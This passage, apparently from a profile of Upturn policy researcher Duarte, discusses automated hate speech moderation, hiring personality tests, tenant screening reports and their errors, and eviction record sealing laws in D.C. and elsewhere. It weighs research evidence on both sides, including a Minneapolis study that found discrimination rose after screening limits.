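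Test results also still depend on which posts are used. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), one model with a full written policy scored from 52 to 100 percent across four groups of posts. Evasion will probably outlast any particular model, because people can keep trying until something gets past the filter.

The best argument for automation is that moderators could never review everything people post, and a harmful post does much of its damage before anyone gets to it. Software can act within seconds, and a matching tool can remove a known video of abuse without making another person watch it.

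*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) supports this argument with measurements. The researchers tested open-source classifiers and Perspective API, a commercial tool, in several languages. Used on its own, the software would have either removed a lot of harmless content or missed much of the hate speech. Its most common mistake was confusing hate speech with ordinary rudeness, a problem Davidson and colleagues had worked on in 2017. Of the 0.5 percent of tweets that the software rated most hateful, an average of 38 percent were offensive but not hateful.

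But it was consistently good at ranking hateful tweets near the top, which is all it has to do if people make the decisions. The researchers simulated such a system and found that roughly 1,000 moderators could prevent much of the exposure to hateful tweets in German. Duarte and her co-authors recommended something close to this approach, and the result makes human review look affordable for a large platform, at least in German. A similar result for Arabic would take at least ten times as many moderators.

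## Hiring and housing at Upturn, 2019 to the present

Duarte moved to Upturn in December 2019, according to The Org. She was a senior policy analyst there in October 2020, a project director by July 2023 and a senior project director by May 2025, and she still held that title in June 2026. Upturn lists among her main projects a letter urging the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to build the Biden administration's commitment to racial equity into its AI priorities. Most of her published work at Upturn is about rental housing, but she also studied how large companies hire.

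### The hiring report

Duarte wrote *Essential Work*, a report on hiring for low-wage hourly jobs, with Aaron Rieke, Urmila Janardan and Mingwei Hsu. Between January 2020 and March 2021 they applied online to 15 companies with more than 200,000 US employees each, for entry-level jobs such as cashier or warehouse worker. They used an author's real name and a generic resume, and recorded each step. The applications showed what employers ask, but not how their software scores the answers. One application per company can't show whether the company treats some groups worse than others.

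Amazon, CVS, Home Depot, Walgreens and Walmart gave applicants personality tests. CVS made applicants choose between "It is important to question authority" and "If my manager tells me to do something, I always do it". Rieke and colleagues doubted that such questions measure the ability to do the job, and worried that they screen out people with disabilities. They described Kyle Behm, an applicant with bipolar disorder who had worked successfully in customer service. A friend told him that Kroger had rejected him because of his personality test. They also suspected that some questions help employers avoid union supporters. This is their weakest objection, because their evidence was mostly a congressional inquiry from 1979.

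They recommended that employers drop personality tests, test only the essential functions of a job, and tell applicants why software rejected them. They also wanted the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination law, to investigate more often without waiting for complaints. It is hard for applicants to complain about a test if they never learn the result. Walmart told the researchers that they had failed an assessment but did not say which one.

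Federal guidelines from 1978 make it even less likely that anyone will examine a particular test. Agencies generally take no action if an employer hires each racial, ethnic or gender group at a rate at least 80 percent of the most successful group's. The agencies don't expect an employer that meets this standard to check each test separately, so a biased test can stay in use if a later hiring step offsets its effect on the overall hiring rates. The guidelines don't cover disability.

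### How companies make a tenant screening report

People applying for apartments also can't see how decisions about them are made. Benfer reports in *Dismantling the "Scarlet E"* that more than 2,000 companies sell landlords background reports on applicants. In comments that Upturn sent the FTC in May 2023, Duarte and Upturn research associate Mariah de Leon explained how companies produce these reports.

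A tenant screening company buys credit, criminal and eviction records from other companies or copies them from court websites. Duarte and Dada (2020) pointed out that court case numbers in Washington, D.C., ran in sequence, so a program could easily generate them and download the cases. The company also sets the criteria for a good tenant, alone or with the landlord. One firm suggests a minimum credit score of 620 on its sample form.

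When someone applies, the company's software looks for records that match the person's name, address or other details, then sorts and labels them. In one sample report, a "negative tradeline" referred to $323 overdue on a student loan.

Many reports also give a score or recommendation. In a sample report from National Tenant Network, an applicant scores 55 out of 100 and "does not meet criteria" because of a court judgment for $1,000. The next page includes a small-print warning that eviction records may be inaccurate.

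The landlord makes the final decision, sometimes without seeing the underlying record. CoreLogic told a property manager that it had found disqualifying records on Mikhail Arroyo, a disabled man applying to move in with his mother. The record was a dismissed arrest for retail theft.

Landlords seem to rely on the scores. In a study by Wonyoung So, a medium risk score was associated with a further 65 percent drop in the odds that a landlord would accept an applicant, which would reduce an even chance to about one in four.

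Many errors occur when screening companies match eviction records to applicants, because the court records usually lack birth dates and Social Security numbers. The three big credit bureaus agreed to stop including civil court records in ordinary credit reports for this reason, but screening companies kept using them. A company that accepts any record with the applicant's name will attribute other people's evictions to some applicants. If it also requires the same address, it will miss many real evictions, since evicted tenants have moved.

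The Urban Institute's *Opening the "Black Box" of Tenant Screening* (2025) found that the risk profiles in a screening dataset depend heavily on subjective decisions about which cases belong to which person, especially when the data include eviction filings. The same applicant could therefore look safe to one company and risky to another. The Eviction Lab's *The Scarlet E* describes a man whom screening software confused with his father. Landlords turned the son away, and he had to move in with relatives.

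It is hard to know how common such mistakes are. Duarte and Tinuola Dada, a research assistant at Upturn, cited 13,346 criminal background reports in which the company First Advantage had included someone else's record, less than 0.4 percent of the 3.5 million it prepared over the period. But the count includes only reports that people disputed, and about three-quarters of all disputes turned out to involve the wrong person's record. Renters have little reason to dispute a report if the apartment will be gone before the company corrects it.

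Records can also be misleading even when they belong to the right person. A court may not have recorded how a case ended, or a company may not have updated its copy of the record. A 2020 study cited by Upturn found that 22 percent of eviction records were ambiguous about the outcome or misrepresented the tenant's history.

### Sealing eviction records at filing

Duarte thinks landlords shouldn't use eviction records even when they are accurate. She and Dada argued this in *Tenant Screening Companies Profit from Eviction Records, Driving Housing Insecurity* (Shelterforce, 2022), calling eviction filings "merely unproven allegations" with "no legitimate value in rental decisions". In Washington, D.C., in 2018, courts dismissed 69 percent of cases over unpaid rent, and only about 5 percent of all filings ended with the tenant's removal. Twenty landlords filed nearly half the cases, and Duarte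 and Dada argued that they were filing repeatedly to intimidate tenants.

A Milwaukee landlords' association replied in the comments under the article. It had examined all 1,101 residential eviction cases filed in Milwaukee County in December 2019. About 93 percent were over unpaid rent. Courts dismissed about half the cases, but usually because the tenant had agreed to pay or move out. The average judgment was $2,672, and tenants paid only 2.9 percent of the judgments.

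The association is right that a dismissal doesn't mean the tenant did nothing wrong. Duarte and Dada had told the D.C. Council that in some courts, dismissed cases include those of tenants who paid what they owed before the hearing. A landlord can learn something about past rent from a filing, so "no legitimate value" goes too far. But a tenant who fell behind after losing a job may now have a new one, or a housing voucher. The National Consumer Law Center's *What States Can Do to Regulate Tenant Screening* notes that there is no evidence that screening companies' recommendations are predictive. RealPage, which sells tenant screening scores, makes landlords agree not to hold it liable if the scores predict badly.

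In July 2022 Duarte and Dada published Upturn's guide to drafting eviction sealing laws. They recommended that courts automatically close each record to the public when the landlord files the case, as California does. Companies often copy records as soon as they appear online, so sealing a case after it ends may be too late. Tenants, landlords and their lawyers would keep access, and researchers and journalists could request it for good cause. Duarte and Dada wanted records to stay sealed as long as possible, even after a landlord wins, because many tenants who lose in court pay their rent and stay.

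In *The "Scarlet E"*, Liao, Ortuzar and colleagues (2025) compared court records from Cook County, Illinois, with a commercial database that landlords use for screening. The state had sealed some pandemic-era cases at filing and others only after they had been public. More than 96 percent of the cases sealed later were still in the database, compared with fewer than 6 percent of those sealed at filing. Nearly all the cases that were sealed at filing but still appeared in the database dated from the first few weeks, before the courts seem to have put the rule into practice. This is strong evidence that Duarte and Dada were right about the timing.

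The effects on tenants were smaller than their language about people being locked out of housing suggests. Liao and colleagues compared tenants whose landlords filed cases just before and just after automatic sealing ended in April 2022. Those with public records were 5.5 percentage points more likely to move within a year, and 3.1 points more likely to be living in someone else's home. However, they moved to slightly less poor neighborhoods and were no more likely to use homeless services, and there was no clear effect on their credit. The researchers could match only a quarter of the tenants to address histories, so the results on moving may not apply to all of them.

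### The D.C. sealing law and the RENTAL Act

Duarte had begun pushing for sealing in her own city two years before the guide. In October 2020 she and Dada submitted *DC Council Testimony on Fair Tenant Screening Act*, which supported a bill to seal many eviction records and a companion bill to make it harder for landlords to reject people over eviction and credit history. They asked the Council to apply both bills to screening companies as well as landlords, and to seal every case that didn't end in a tenant's removal. They asked it only to consider sealing cases as soon as they're filed, in a way that would still let housing advocates find and help tenants facing eviction.

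Upturn joined a coalition that had worked on these issues since 2015. In 2022 the Council passed a law with eviction protections, limits on tenant screening and automatic sealing of eviction cases that don't end in a judgment for the landlord. D.C. landlords also may not consider such cases when choosing tenants, according to comments that Duarte and de Leon wrote for Upturn in July 2023.

This was a substantial gain, but the Council did not adopt sealing at filing, which its racial equity office had called for. The Illinois results suggest that screening companies will have copied many D.C. cases before the court seals them. Legal Aid lawyers have found sealed D.C. records in Bloomberg Law's research database. The ban on considering these records should help, but tenants will struggle to enforce it when a report contains only a score.

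In 2025 the Council took up the RENTAL Act, a bill to speed up evictions. Affordable housing developers had asked for this, citing a crisis of unpaid rent. Supporters said the bill would return the court to its pre-pandemic timelines and improve public safety, according to Korber (2025), a Legal Aid attorney who disputed both claims.

Duarte and Janardan (2025), in *Testimony Against the RENTAL Act's Gutting of DC Tenants' Eviction Protections*, argued that the bill would leave more tenants with public eviction records, even though it would not change the rules for sealing them. Many D.C. cases end in a settlement in which the tenant either stays and pays over time or agrees to move out, and the court seals those records within 30 days. With less notice, more tenants would miss their hearings and lose by default, and their records would stay public for three years.

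They also opposed the bill's change to rent payments during a court case. Landlords can ask a judge to order the tenant to pay the court monthly until the case ends. A tenant whose apartment has serious defects can ask for a lower amount at a "Bell hearing", named after a 1970 case. The bill would have made judges order the full rent first and consider the defects later.

Duarte and Janardan checked all 20 Bell hearings in May 2025. Judges granted the landlord's request for payments in 17 and changed the amount in only one, where the tenant proved water damage, mice and inadequate heat. This is good evidence that landlords could already get payment orders. It also suggests that few tenants would lose a reduction under the new rule, although the consequences could be severe for those who did, because a tenant who misses a payment can lose the right to raise the defects as a defense, or lose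 the case. The count doesn't show how long landlords wait for a decision, which was one of the main complaints behind the bill.

The Council approved the bill 10–2 in its first vote on July 28, 2025. According to *Tell the DC Council, don't let the RENTAL Act pass!*, an opponents' campaign page, that version cut the notice period from 30 days to 10 before a landlord can file over unpaid rent, and from 30 days to 14 before a hearing. Ionescu (2025) reported in *Proposed DC RENTAL Law Would Harm Black and Low-Income Residents* that the Council's racial equity office had warned the proposal would harm those groups. Before the final vote, a coalition pointed out in a September letter, published by Bread for the City (2025), that evictions had reached a ten-year high the previous year.

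### Portable reports and application fees

Rental applicants usually pay for the reports that landlords use to screen them. The nonrefundable fees are typically $40 to $59 per adult. Some states have tried to cut this cost with portable reports, which a renter buys once and shows to several landlords. In August 2024, de Leon and Duarte published an Upturn brief opposing this approach.

The savings could be large in theory. Someone who applies for six apartments at $50 per application pays $300, while a portable report costs about $30 to $65. But three of the six states with such laws let landlords refuse the reports. The reports typically expire after 30 days, and one company's $39.95 version can be used only three times. Renters with poor credit or an eviction record are likely to search longer, so they may have to buy several.

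More fundamentally, De Leon and Duarte objected that these laws help establish the kind of screening the two want to end. Five of the six states require a portable report to include a credit report, and at least four require a criminal background check. They proposed banning application fees altogether, in a way that improves on the bans in Vermont and Massachusetts, and letting landlords check proof of income.

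Landlords would probably recover some of the cost of screening through higher rents, but that still seems fairer than charging people who never get an apartment. Where a fee ban can't pass, a portable report that landlords have to accept would help many renters, and de Leon and Duarte suggested ways to improve such laws. California's AB 1963, as introduced, would require landlords to accept the reports for 45 days and bar them from charging those applicants a screening fee, according to the California Apartment Association's *Rental application bill would impose new screening rules on housing providers*. This would stop landlords from refusing the reports, but it wouldn't settle what the reports should contain.

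### Landlords' objections and the Minneapolis study

Landlords argue that they own the property and bear the losses if a tenant damages it or stops paying, so they should be able to check an applicant's history. MassLandlords, a landlord association, argued in *URGENT*, its appeal against a Massachusetts sealing bill, that a court case between a landlord and a tenant is relevant because "one or both of them are in the wrong". That is a reason to check how the case ended, but many screening reports omit the outcome. One reader of the Shelterforce article proposed publishing complete records instead of sealing them, so that landlords could tell an eviction from a dismissed filing. This would help if landlords read the details, but some say they reject anyone with an eviction record, whatever the outcome.

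Screening companies say that applying the same rules to every applicant protects landlords from discrimination claims. One executive told a researcher that landlords liked SafeRent's "red, yellow, green lights" because their staff "don't have to think". Duarte and Dada replied that uniform rules can still have a disparate impact, since Black renters in Washington are far more likely to have eviction records. But if landlords have less information about individuals, they may rely more on stereotypes.

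There is evidence that this happened in Minneapolis, which in 2020 restricted landlords' use of criminal, eviction and credit histories and minimum income requirements. For *The impact of renter protection policies on rental housing discrimination*, Gorzig and Rho (2026) sent landlords emails from fictitious renters whose names suggested they were white, African American or Somali American. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Unintended consequences of limiting rental screening*, they answered more than 6,700 listings from six months before the policy took effect to six months after, using neighboring St. Paul for comparison.

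Discrimination against African American and Somali American men increased after the change. The increase was largest for apartments with two or more bedrooms and in historically Black neighborhoods, according to a summary of the research titled *The Impact of Limiting Applicant Information on Rental Housing Discrimination*.

This is the most serious evidence against Duarte's approach, because the policy appears to have harmed some of the people it was meant to help. Minneapolis restricted several kinds of information at once, so the study doesn't show that sealing eviction records alone would have the same effect. It also measured replies to emails, not who got an apartment, so it doesn't measure how many people with old records found homes because of the policy.

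Evidence from Illinois can't answer the question because the state's sealing policy was temporary, and Liao and colleagues thought it unlikely to have changed landlords' behavior enough to measure. A permanent law might lead landlords to demand larger deposits or to avoid applicants they assume have records. De Leon and Duarte's proposal to keep proof of income might reduce such assumptions, because landlords would still know whether an applicant could afford the rent. Cities that limit screening should also test landlords for discrimination, as Gorzig and Rho did.

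### Federal policy in 2026

In their 2023 comments, Duarte and de Leon asked the FTC to treat screening based on criminal, eviction and credit histories as an unfair practice, extending the argument Duarte had made in 2018 about targeted advertising. They also asked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to act against automated matching, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) to declare that scores and recommendations violate the Fair Housing Act.

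HUD moved partway toward their position in 2024, when it issued guidance that screening based on these three kinds of records was "particularly likely" to lead to discrimination. Duarte presented at a November 2024 webinar on using the guidance, listed in PolicyLink's *From Policy to Practice* (2024).

In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority. The next month, the consumer bureau withdrew its 2024 advisory opinion on background screening, and Benfer warned that cuts to federal watchdogs left little guarantee that anyone would enforce the accuracy rules for screening reports. In 2026 testimony for a state screening bill, the Maryland Center on Economic Policy described federal oversight of the industry as slight.

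The executive order did not repeal the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate impact claims under it. Renters can therefore still sue, although a lawsuit is slow and expensive for someone who needs an apartment now. Voucher holders did so in 2022, when they challenged SafeRent's scores for ignoring the value of their vouchers.

States can do more before a landlord rejects anyone. Twenty states and Washington, D.C., had adopted eviction sealing laws by September 2025, according to Benfer, although not all were in effect and few seal records before a case ends. Delaware and North Dakota adopted theirs that year, the National Low Income Housing Coalition reported. The Maryland bill would bar landlords from knowingly rejecting tenants over most sealed eviction records and help applicants get a copy of the report used against them.
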